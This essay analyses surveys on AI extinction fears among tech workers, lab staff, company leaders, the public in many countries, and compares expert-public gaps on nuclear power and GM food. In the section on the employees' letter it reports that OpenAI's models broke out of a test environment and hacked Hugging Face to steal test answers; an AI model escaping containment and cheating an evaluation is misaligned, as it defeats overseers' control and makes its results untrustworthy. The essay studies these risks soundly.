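People whose income depends on a technology have a reason to play down its dangers. Some do so knowingly to protect sales, and others come to believe the dangers are small because that makes their work easier to live with. Consistent with this, surveys of toxicologists and nuclear scientists found that those in industry saw less risk than those at universities. If AI is similar, people in the industry should worry less about catastrophe than outsiders do.

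### Technology workers and industry researchers

So far, surveys don't show this. When YouGov asked Americans in early 2026 how concerned they were that a technology would end the human race, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned, against 41% of all adults. The gap is too small to mean anything, and it reverses if we leave out people who gave no opinion, who made up 6% of those with technology experience and 14% of all adults. Among the rest, the shares were 46% and 48%.

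The prediction is more accurate for everyday harms. People with experience in the industry were less likely than others to worry about technology's effect on attention span (64% compared with 72%) and on physical health (52% compared with 59%).

However, "technology" covers much more than AI, so a respondent could have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. The group also includes anyone who once worked in the industry, such as someone who sold phones in 1998 and no longer depends on the industry for income.

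The AI Impacts survey of AI researchers is more relevant. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in both industry and academia gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Karanam reports that 3% of respondents to the University College London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, and that this share was also about the same in industry and academia.

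Industry researchers were somewhat more hopeful than academics about long-run outcomes. The median industry researcher gave a 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% for the median academic. Both gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. One group could still have a larger alarmed minority despite the equal medians, but the survey report doesn't give each group's mean response, which would help check this.

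"Industry" here covers any company that employs AI researchers, including banks and makers of medical scanners. Many academics also depend on AI for grants and consulting work, so comparing industry and academic researchers doesn't separate people with a financial interest in AI from people without one.

### Inside the leading laboratories

Neither survey separates out the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of their employees, or of AI chief executives. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the nearest substitute. It reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025, with seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. The interviews were about AI that automates AI research, which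 could make systems improve faster than people can understand or control them.

Twenty of the 25 researchers called automated research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the unconcerned were academics. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

Interviewees described professional pressures opposite to those the prediction assumes. Company staff said they regularly discussed these dangers at work and that their leaders encouraged them to. A PhD student said that academics who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics might fear losing funding. Sceptics, however, said that AI companies gain from exaggerating what their systems will be able to do because they need investors.

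The interviews are more useful for suggesting explanations than for measuring how common a view is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

One explanation from the interviews is a selection effect, since "deep believers" in very powerful AI often leave academia for the companies. This could hide a real tendency for employees to play down danger. Suppose 20% of all AI researchers are worried about extinction, and worried researchers are three times as likely as others to join a company known for safety. The share of worried people among its recruits would be

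(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%

If a quarter of the worried recruits then stopped worrying because of their work there, 32% of the staff would still be worried. That would be a larger share than in the rest of the field, even though working at the company had made people less worried. To measure how the job changes people's views, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they joined.

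Selection also affects who stays. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, had joined the company for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI. When someone leaves out of fear, the average level of concern among the remaining staff falls, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks but were locked in a race. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, this counts against the idea that money dulls concern, since senior staff usually own more shares. But the most worried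 people may also have joined earliest and risen furthest. Both men were giving impressions of their colleagues, which are weaker evidence than a survey.

### The employees' letter

The largest public expression of concern by staff at AI labs is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The letter warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human understanding or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

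On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total later passed 1,300. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening:

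| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages don't measure how many employees are worried. Worried employees may not have signed because they hadn't heard of the letter, distrust government, or think the request is far too weak. Trask counted signatures within a day of publication, and organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. The staff totals are also rough. The Google total is far too small to cover the whole company, yet the Google signatories include people in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business.

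Signing the letter doesn't show that someone fears extinction, either. The letter doesn't mention extinction, and Mowshowitz, who supports it, thinks its vagueness helped attract signatures. One OpenAI signatory, Leo Gao, wrote that companies must coordinate a slowdown "to survive". Another, Dean Ball, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The share of Anthropic's employees who fear extinction could therefore be well below 9.8% or close to 100%.

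Comparing the companies is a little more informative, since everyone had the same text to sign. Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, which fits Coxon's description. But Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic had signed, so employees there may have felt safer signing or felt some pressure to sign. Both companies endorsed the letter, so employees risked little by signing, although nearly a quarter of those who signed on the first day still did so anonymously.

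### Why would a company leader warn about the product?

Two heads of AI companies have gone further than the letter. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence.

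One interpretation is that such warnings are statements against interest, like a confession. It has three premises. Telling the world that your product could kill everyone is bad for business. People seldom damage their own business by saying things they don't believe. And the heads of AI companies know more than outsiders about what is coming. If all three hold, the warnings are evidence of danger. The third is the hardest to establish, since AI experts have no proven skill at forecasting extinction.

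Critics dispute the first premise, arguing that warnings work as advertising because they imply the product is extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investors. Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. They argue that frightened politicians pass strict rules, and that complying costs a small company about as much as a large one, which gives established companies an advantage over newcomers. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.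 He had already argued in September that AI companies should slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline them, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

The suspicion extends beyond the right. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), published in the left-leaning New Republic, calls for regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

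Even if the charge of regulatory capture is correct, it doesn't show that the danger is small, because a rule can enrich the company that proposed it and still be necessary. Sacks also thinks the fear is excessive, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that it was "becoming a panic", but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

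Sincere belief, advertising and regulatory capture lead us to expect different behaviour:

| What to check | If leaders believe the warnings | If the warnings are advertising | If they are a bid for favourable rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private conversations | As worried as in public | Calmer than in public | Calmer than in public |
| When the warnings began | Often before the speaker had anything to sell | When there was a product or shares to sell | When rules looked likely |
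| Documents for investors | Danger mentioned reluctantly | Danger emphasised | No clear prediction |
| Rules they support | Some that are costly to their own company | Vague or distant ones | Ones that cost rivals more |
| Changes of position | Follow new evidence of danger | Follow sales needs | Follow the company's place in the race |

The little evidence about private conversations suggests that company leaders' worries are sincere. One of the anonymous company researchers told Field and colleagues that leaders raised these worries unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. An anonymous employee gains little by promoting the company, but might still do so out of habit or loyalty.

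Some warnings also came before the speaker had an AI company to promote. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Anthropic's founders say they started the company largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers while gaining its benefits. For such people, worry was a reason for entering the business and can't have originally come from it, though being in the business could still affect how loudly they express that worry.

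Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, is a useful test because its purpose is to sell shares. In it, the company tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section has about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's did (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). That length is poor evidence of alarm, because many of the risks are mundane, such as losing key staff (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Companies also have a legal reason to list even remote dangers, because shareholders can sue over an omitted risk.

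How much the filing emphasizes the danger is more revealing. Mowshowitz (2026) read it closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company. He is himself very worried about extinction and might find any prospectus too mild. But if he is right, Anthropic's lawyers and bankers don't seem to think that talk of extinction sells shares, which counts against the advertising explanation.

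The rules that leaders support are harder to interpret. Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, but a company in the lead can benefit from a rule that slows everyone. In September, Altman and Musk both responded favourably to his call for a slowdown. They would have had less reason to do so if the plan mainly helped Anthropic and hurt their own companies, though all three companies could gain an advantage over smaller ones. But the chief scientists of two young companies, Thinking Machines and Inherent, signed the employees' letter.

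Amodei has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's, as Willison (2026) describes. A crackdown would directly protect Anthropic's business, which fits the capture explanation well. But his call also fits a sincere fear of dangerous abilities spreading, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Altman's changes of position give some support to both sides. In 2023 he urged the Senate to license AI developers, but in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). No comparable evidence that AI was safe had appeared in between, so commercial or political convenience is the likelier reason. But after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, he said that "we may have to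 pace the rate of AI development" and that OpenAI had paused its own model training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. This change followed new evidence of danger, and the pause presumably put the company at some disadvantage. The pause was short, though, and OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

Sacks's demand that companies slow down by themselves can't show which leaders are sincere. A leader who believes that AI could kill everyone, and that competitors are less careful, has a reason to stay ahead of them. A leader who only wants profit would also keep going. A better test would be whether the companies accept a binding rule that hurts the leading company more than its competitors, such as one that makes it wait while they catch up. It would also help to see whether Amodei still wants a slowdown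 if Anthropic falls behind.

Advertising seems a weak explanation for why these people became worried. Self-interest better explains which remedies they favour and when they speak up. The case for sincerity is strongest for employees like Coxon, who gave up his job to issue his warning.

Other companies' silence is no more reliable as a sign that their leaders see little danger. Neither the Chinese developer DeepSeek nor its leaders discuss extreme risks, but the authorities in Beijing have told the company not to talk to the media without approval, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025). Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while the leaders of its parent company, Google, don't.

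### How the public hears the warnings

Most Americans have little trust in the people issuing these warnings. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in AI company leaders, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so many people must be worried without trusting the leaders. Distrust may add to the worry, because a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of people you don't trust. But the question was about trust in general, and someone who thinks Amodei is greedy could still believe him when he says his product is dangerous.

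The research firm Engagious tested this more directly by playing messages about AI risk to focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds in July and August. In the first round, a message cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach, and reported a sizeable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the breach, and many were horrified.

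Engagious doesn't name a client or funder in its summary, so we don't know who commissioned the tests. The summary is about how to build support for safety rules, which suggests the client favours them. Focus groups are too small to show how common a reaction is among all liberals or conservatives, and the firm gives no percentages. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as adding an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from dropping the company leaders.

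Participants in the first round supported the six policies Engagious tested, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A voter may dismiss Amodei's warnings about extinction and still want the government to regulate his company.

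## Differences between countries

Americans are among the people most uneasy about AI worldwide. Half of them are more concerned than excited about it, compared with 16% of South Koreans. But the large international surveys measure only general concern about AI, and there is much less evidence on how many people outside the United States fear extinction from AI.

### General concern in 25 countries

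In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. The choices were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers from 5,023 Americans and 28,333 people elsewhere. With about 1,200 people in each country outside the US, a gap of less than four points between two of those countries could easily be noise.

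The table shows the countries at both ends and some in between. The last two columns come from other questions in the same project.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Had heard a lot about AI | Trusted own country to regulate AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 47% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% | 45% | 37% |
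| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% | 44% | 65% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 22% | 36% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 3% | 34% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 41% | 57% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% | 18% | 74% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 51% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 53% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% | 36% | 72% |
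| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 14% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 21% | 55% |

Israel and South Korea were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Fewer than half of people in each country were mainly excited, and most South Koreans had mixed feelings.

National averages hide large differences by age. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, but only 18% of those under 35 were. In the United States, the figures were 54% and 47%. The two countries therefore differed much more among people under 35 than among those aged 50 and over. In about half of the 25 countries, less educated people were more likely than others to be mainly concerned.

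Ipsos, a polling company, asks people separately whether AI excites them and whether it makes them nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, includes Ipsos's spring 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Overall, 52% agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half were nervous. North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous.

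Asking about nervousness and excitement separately can show changes that Pew's single question would miss. In India, the share of people who were nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country, but the share who were excited also rose by two points.

### Fear of extinction outside the United States

Britain has the longest polling record. In 2016, when YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden ten-point rise. If the share was still about 5% before the rise, it reached about 15%, close to the 16% of Americans who picked AI in a similar YouGov poll in August 2025. On this evidence, Britons and Americans are about equally likely to consider AI a leading extinction risk, although the British figure is two years older.

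Fewer people name AI when they have to think of the dangers themselves. In a later survey, British adults named the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without seeing a list. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction.

YouGov asked Britons a broader question in December 2025 and got a much higher figure, with 75% concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. Someone who fears mass unemployment or the end of privacy could reasonably agree, so the question doesn't measure concern about extinction.

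The international surveys provide no comparable figure for continental Europe, China, India or Japan, because neither Pew's question nor the Ipsos statements mention extinction. Fewer Germans than Americans are uneasy about AI in daily life, but this doesn't show that Germans fear extinction less, since the two kinds of concern haven't risen and fallen together even within the United States.

### Researchers who studied in Asia

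In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers who had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. But the researchers who had studied in Asia also gave a higher median probability to "extremely good" long-run outcomes, at 15% compared with 10% among those who had studied in North America.

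Hope and fear can rise together because both extreme prosperity and extinction require AI to become very powerful. Suppose one researcher expects AI to be useful but unremarkable, like the spreadsheet. She might give a 3% chance to utopia, 3% to disaster and 94% to something in between. A colleague who expects AI to transform everything might give 15% to each extreme, which makes him both more hopeful and more afraid than she is. Researchers from Asian universities did give a date 11 years earlier than the others for when they expected machines to outperform people at every task.

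This explanation fits only part of the evidence. On the question about long-run outcomes, which assumes such machines exist, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in every region. Researchers from Asian universities were more optimistic on this question, with a median of 10% for moderately bad outcomes, compared with 15% for researchers from North American universities. Their greater fear appeared only when they were asked directly about extinction or disempowerment.

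They probably didn't give higher answers there just because they thought powerful AI was more likely to arrive at all. For that to double the estimate from 5% to 10%, they would have to consider its arrival twice as likely, say 90% instead of 45%. An 11-year difference in timing doesn't suggest so large a gap, especially as three-quarters of the answers to the extinction question came from versions with no time limit.

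Much of the doubling may come from people's preference for round numbers. In the whole sample, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. A group's median reaches 10% once just over half of its members answer that high. If 51% of researchers from Asian universities and 45% of the rest gave at least 10%, the medians could still be 10% and 5%. The true difference may be larger, but we can't tell from the medians alone.

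Place of study is also a poor substitute for nationality. A Chinese researcher with a first degree from Beijing may have worked in California for 15 years, and an Indian who went to college in Boston counts as North American. The category "Asia" combines countries whose publics gave Pew very different answers. The researchers had all published at leading AI venues, so they can tell us little about what ordinary people in China or India think.

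### Who takes part in the surveys

Some of the differences between countries come from how pollsters find respondents. Ipsos relies mainly on online panels, which in poorer countries tend to miss people who are rural, less educated or seldom online. Pew interviewed people face to face in ten countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria.

Indonesia is one of the most excited countries in the Ipsos data, but in Pew's survey only 14% of Indonesians were mainly excited and 32% were mainly concerned, both close to the median for all 25 countries. The questions differ, since an Indonesian who is both excited and nervous can say so to Ipsos but would count as "equally both" for Pew. But the samples probably differ too. 43% of the Indonesians Pew interviewed had heard nothing at all about AI, and such people are unlikely to be common on Ipsos's online panel.

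Missing these people matters because those who are online less tend to be more concerned. In Greece, 20% of people who used the internet almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of everyone else. A poll of only the constant users would have placed Greece next to India and Israel instead of among the most concerned countries.

The problem is even clearer in a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, which Stanford HAI also reports. Over 80% of employees in India and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work. In Pew's survey, only 46% of Indian adults and 61% of Nigerian adults had heard even a little about AI. Employees are only part of the adult population, which may explain some of the gap, but the Melbourne survey was also conducted online, and its Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated. The differences between countries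 remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. But those controls don't account for every difference between Nigerians on an online panel and Nigerians of the same age and education who have never used the internet.

Face-to-face interviews have a different problem, which is that many people have no opinion to report. In India, 26% didn't answer Pew's question about their feelings. Excluding them raises the share who were mainly concerned from 19% to 26%. In Kenya, about half of adults had heard nothing about AI, but only 10% gave no answer. At least four in ten Kenyan adults therefore said how AI made them feel without having said they had heard of it. They had little to base their answers on beyond the interviewer's description of AI as a technology designed to learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures.

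### Scales and translation

People in different countries may also use the same answer options differently. Psychologists have found that Japanese and Chinese students choose the middle of a rating scale more often than American students do, and the ends less often. If South Koreans have a similar habit, the 61% who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited may include many who lean toward one or the other.

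Pew's question about trust gives some support to this. Asked how much they trusted their own country to regulate AI, only 14% of Japanese and 15% of South Koreans chose either "a lot" or "no trust at all", the lowest shares of the 25 countries. The share was 23% in the United States and 73% in India. But Japanese respondents don't always avoid the extremes, since 39% chose "no trust at all" when asked about China.

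We can reduce the effect of this preference for the middle option by looking only at people who took a side. Among them, 83% of Americans, 64% of Japanese and 42% of South Koreans were mainly concerned. Japan moves closer to the United States, but the gap between Americans and South Koreans remains about as wide as before. The preference therefore can't explain why South Koreans seem so relaxed, unless those who chose the middle option are mostly worried.

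Ipsos asks people to agree or disagree with statements, so a tendency to agree regardless of content could distort its results. Respondents who agree with everything would appear both excited and nervous. That pattern doesn't fit the results from China and Indonesia, where excitement was high but nervousness wasn't.

Translation is harder to rule out. The English word "concerned" covers anything from mild interest to fear, and a translator may have to pick a stronger or weaker word. In Pew's data, countries that share a language often gave similar answers. The share who were mainly concerned was 39% in Spain, 39% in Argentina and 35% in Mexico, even though these countries differ in wealth and in how much people trust their governments to regulate AI. The share was also high in the United States, Australia and Canada (45%), though lower in the United Kingdom. A shared translation, shared news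 or a shared culture could each produce this pattern.

To separate differences in opinion from differences in how people use the answer options, researchers can describe the same imaginary person to respondents in every country and ask how concerned she is. She might, for example, think about AI's dangers once a week but still use it. If Koreans call her "slightly concerned" and Americans call her "very concerned", researchers can adjust for that difference when they compare how concerned people in each country say they are.

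### Income, work, media and trust

National income predicts awareness of AI much better than it predicts worry about it. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per person and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI. But rich countries appear at both ends of the table on concern, and Brazil, which is much poorer than Australia, has almost the same level of concern.

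Economic growth is a more promising explanation, since people whose lives have improved quickly may expect the next technology to help them too. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be the most convinced that it will benefit their economies. This is weak evidence, because people who already like AI will expect good things from it. Japan's and Italy's economies have also both grown slowly for decades, but Italians were far more likely than Japanese people to be mainly concerned about AI.

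Expectations about jobs fit the pattern better. In Stanford HAI's report, more than 60% of people in Japan, South Korea, India, Nigeria and Mexico expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while about two-thirds in the United States and Canada expected it to eliminate jobs. In Pew's survey, concern about AI was about average in Mexico and below average in the other four hopeful countries. Fear for jobs could therefore explain much of the difference in general concern, but we would learn little from it about extinction.

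Experience of AI at work might also make people more comfortable with it. In the Melbourne survey, countries where more employees used AI tended to have more employees who trusted it. But people may use AI because they already trust it, and the highest figures come from some of the least representative samples. South Korea also fits this explanation poorly, because its employees reported some of the lowest employer support for learning about AI, yet its public was the least concerned of all.

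None of these surveys measured how alarming news coverage is in each country. The nearest measure is how much people had heard or read about AI. Across Pew's 25 countries, the share who had heard a lot has a weak positive correlation (about 0.36) with the share who were mainly concerned. Within many countries, though, people who had heard a lot were more likely to be mainly excited. In South Korea, 39% of them were, against 19% of those who had heard a little. More people had heard a lot about AI in Japan than in the United States, but far fewer were mainly concerned. This is another reason to doubt that the amount of coverage matters much, though its tone still could.

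The evidence that trust in government explains the differences is somewhat better. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between trusting one's own country to regulate AI and being mainly concerned is about −0.5, so differences in trust could account for about a quarter of the variation between countries. The Ipsos data for the United States fit this pattern: 31% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country, compared with 81% in Singapore.

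There are large exceptions, however. In South Korea, Sweden and Spain, 55% of people trusted their country, but 16%, 31% and 39% respectively were mainly concerned. Australians trusted their country far more than Americans trusted theirs, and were just as concerned. Groups within a country can also differ in trust but not in concern. In 2025, Republicans and Democrats in America were equally concerned about AI, but 54% of Republicans trusted their country, compared with 36% of Democrats.

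Even where people who trust their government to regulate AI are less concerned about it, trust may not be the cause. In Greece, 51% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. Confidence in the government may make people less worried, but enthusiasm for AI may also make them think it is easy to regulate. Or some people may be more optimistic about everything. Researchers could learn more by following the same people through a change of government, to see whether those who gain trust become less worried about AI.

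## Experts and the public on nuclear power, GM food, nanotechnology and AI

Experts and lay people disagreed about the risks of new technologies long before AI. The difference between their answers to the same question is called the expert–public gap. The best-known examples are nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food, which have frightened the public more than they have frightened scientists. If AI is similar, fear of extinction may only show that people misunderstand the technology, but the comparison works only if AI resembles nuclear power and GM food in the ways that made scientists' reassurance worth believing.

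### Dread and the unknown

In a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic set out the leading explanation of the gap. He drew on research from the 1970s with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, described in *Rating the Risks*, in which they asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Participants then gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant 20 times as risky.

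Three lay groups from Eugene, Oregon, took part: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), college students, and members of the Active Club, a business and service club. The fourth group was 15 people from around the country who assessed risks professionally. The table shows where each group ranked some of the items, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Item | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
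| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts were far less worried than the others about nuclear power, but more worried about surgery, swimming and X-rays. *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) reports that most radiation specialists likewise rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but rate medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, as more risky.

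Slovic and his colleagues found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' risk scores followed these estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.92, while the lay groups' correlations were between 0.50 and 0.62. The experts seemed to take "risk" to mean the number of people something kills each year.

Lay people expected nuclear power to kill few people in a normal year, but almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if the following year was disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official reactor safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers, and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any one year.

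Participants also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily and whether science understands it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers reduced them to two dimensions. *Dread risk* is high when people feel that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and likely to be fatal. *Unknown risk* is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Participants rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of the scale on all nine characteristics.

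Dread was the better predictor of how lay people judged a hazard. The more they dreaded it, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The experts' risk scores had no clear relationship with any of the nine characteristics. Slovic argued that lay people's broader idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether those in danger have any say.

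Extinction by AI would score very high on both dimensions. It would kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk, and nobody could undo it. It has also never happened, and researchers disagree about whether it could. An ordinary chatbot would score much lower, since people choose to use it and can stop. People who answer a general question about AI may be picturing a chatbot, which would help explain why concern about AI in general and concern about extinction don't always rise and fall together.

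The Argument's poll found that even people who say extinction by AI is likely rarely treat AI as a political priority. If dread were all that mattered, it should be one of the public's greatest fears. But Slovic's participants were rating things that already existed, and dread probably affects people less when they half suspect that the danger is science fiction.

Counting deaths the way Slovic's experts did doesn't make AI look safe either. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecasts for extinction by AI were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Spread over the 78 years to 2100, and with a population of eight billion, these become

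0.0038 × 8 billion / 78 = about 390,000 expected deaths a year

0.03 × 8 billion / 78 = about 3.1 million expected deaths a year

Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Someone who ranked hazards purely by expected deaths would therefore consider AI a major one even on the superforecasters' estimate, though the same method made nuclear power look minor. But the AI figures are forecasts that nobody can check, whereas the road toll comes mainly from records of deaths.

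### The gap on GM food and nuclear power

The most cited measurement of the gap between experts and the public is Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists’ Views on Science and Society* (2015). Pew asked the same questions of a random sample of 2,002 American adults and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to Live Science's *From GMOs to Climate, Public Disagrees with Scientists*.

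| Opinion | Scientists | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GM food is generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% |
| Food grown with pesticides is generally safe to eat | 68% | 28% |
| Favour building more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% |
| Favour more offshore oil drilling | 32% | 52% |
| Favour more fracking for oil and gas | 31% | 39% |
| Population growth will be a major problem | 82% | 59% |

Scientists were less worried than the public about the first three subjects but more worried about the rest, so they are not always the calmer group. They were also far more likely to call climate change a very serious problem (77%, compared with 33% of the public in a 2013 survey).

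Ignorance can account for only part of the gap between scientists and the public on GM food. Among college graduates, 49% thought it was safe, which is 12 points above the share of the whole public but 39 points below the share of scientists. Two-thirds of the public also said scientists didn't clearly understand the health effects of GM crops, which gave them little reason to accept scientists' reassurance.

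The gap has changed since 2015, though the evidence on GM food is unclear. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey* (2016), from a site that favours crop biotechnology, reported a sharp improvement in public opinion because 39% of Americans considered GM food worse for their health than other food, whereas 57% had called it unsafe in the earlier survey. But these figures come from different questions. Someone who thinks all supermarket food is unsafe could call GM food unsafe without considering it worse than other food. When Pew repeated the newer question in 2018, the share who thought GM food was worse had risen to 49%.

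The public has moved towards the scientists' view on nuclear power. Pew found that 43% of Americans favoured more nuclear plants in 2020 and 56% in 2024. Reactors didn't become much safer in those four years, but energy prices jumped in 2022, and people tend to see a technology as less risky when they see more benefit in it. If the same happens with AI, fear could fall as it becomes more useful, even if the danger stays the same.

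### Scientists who raised the alarm

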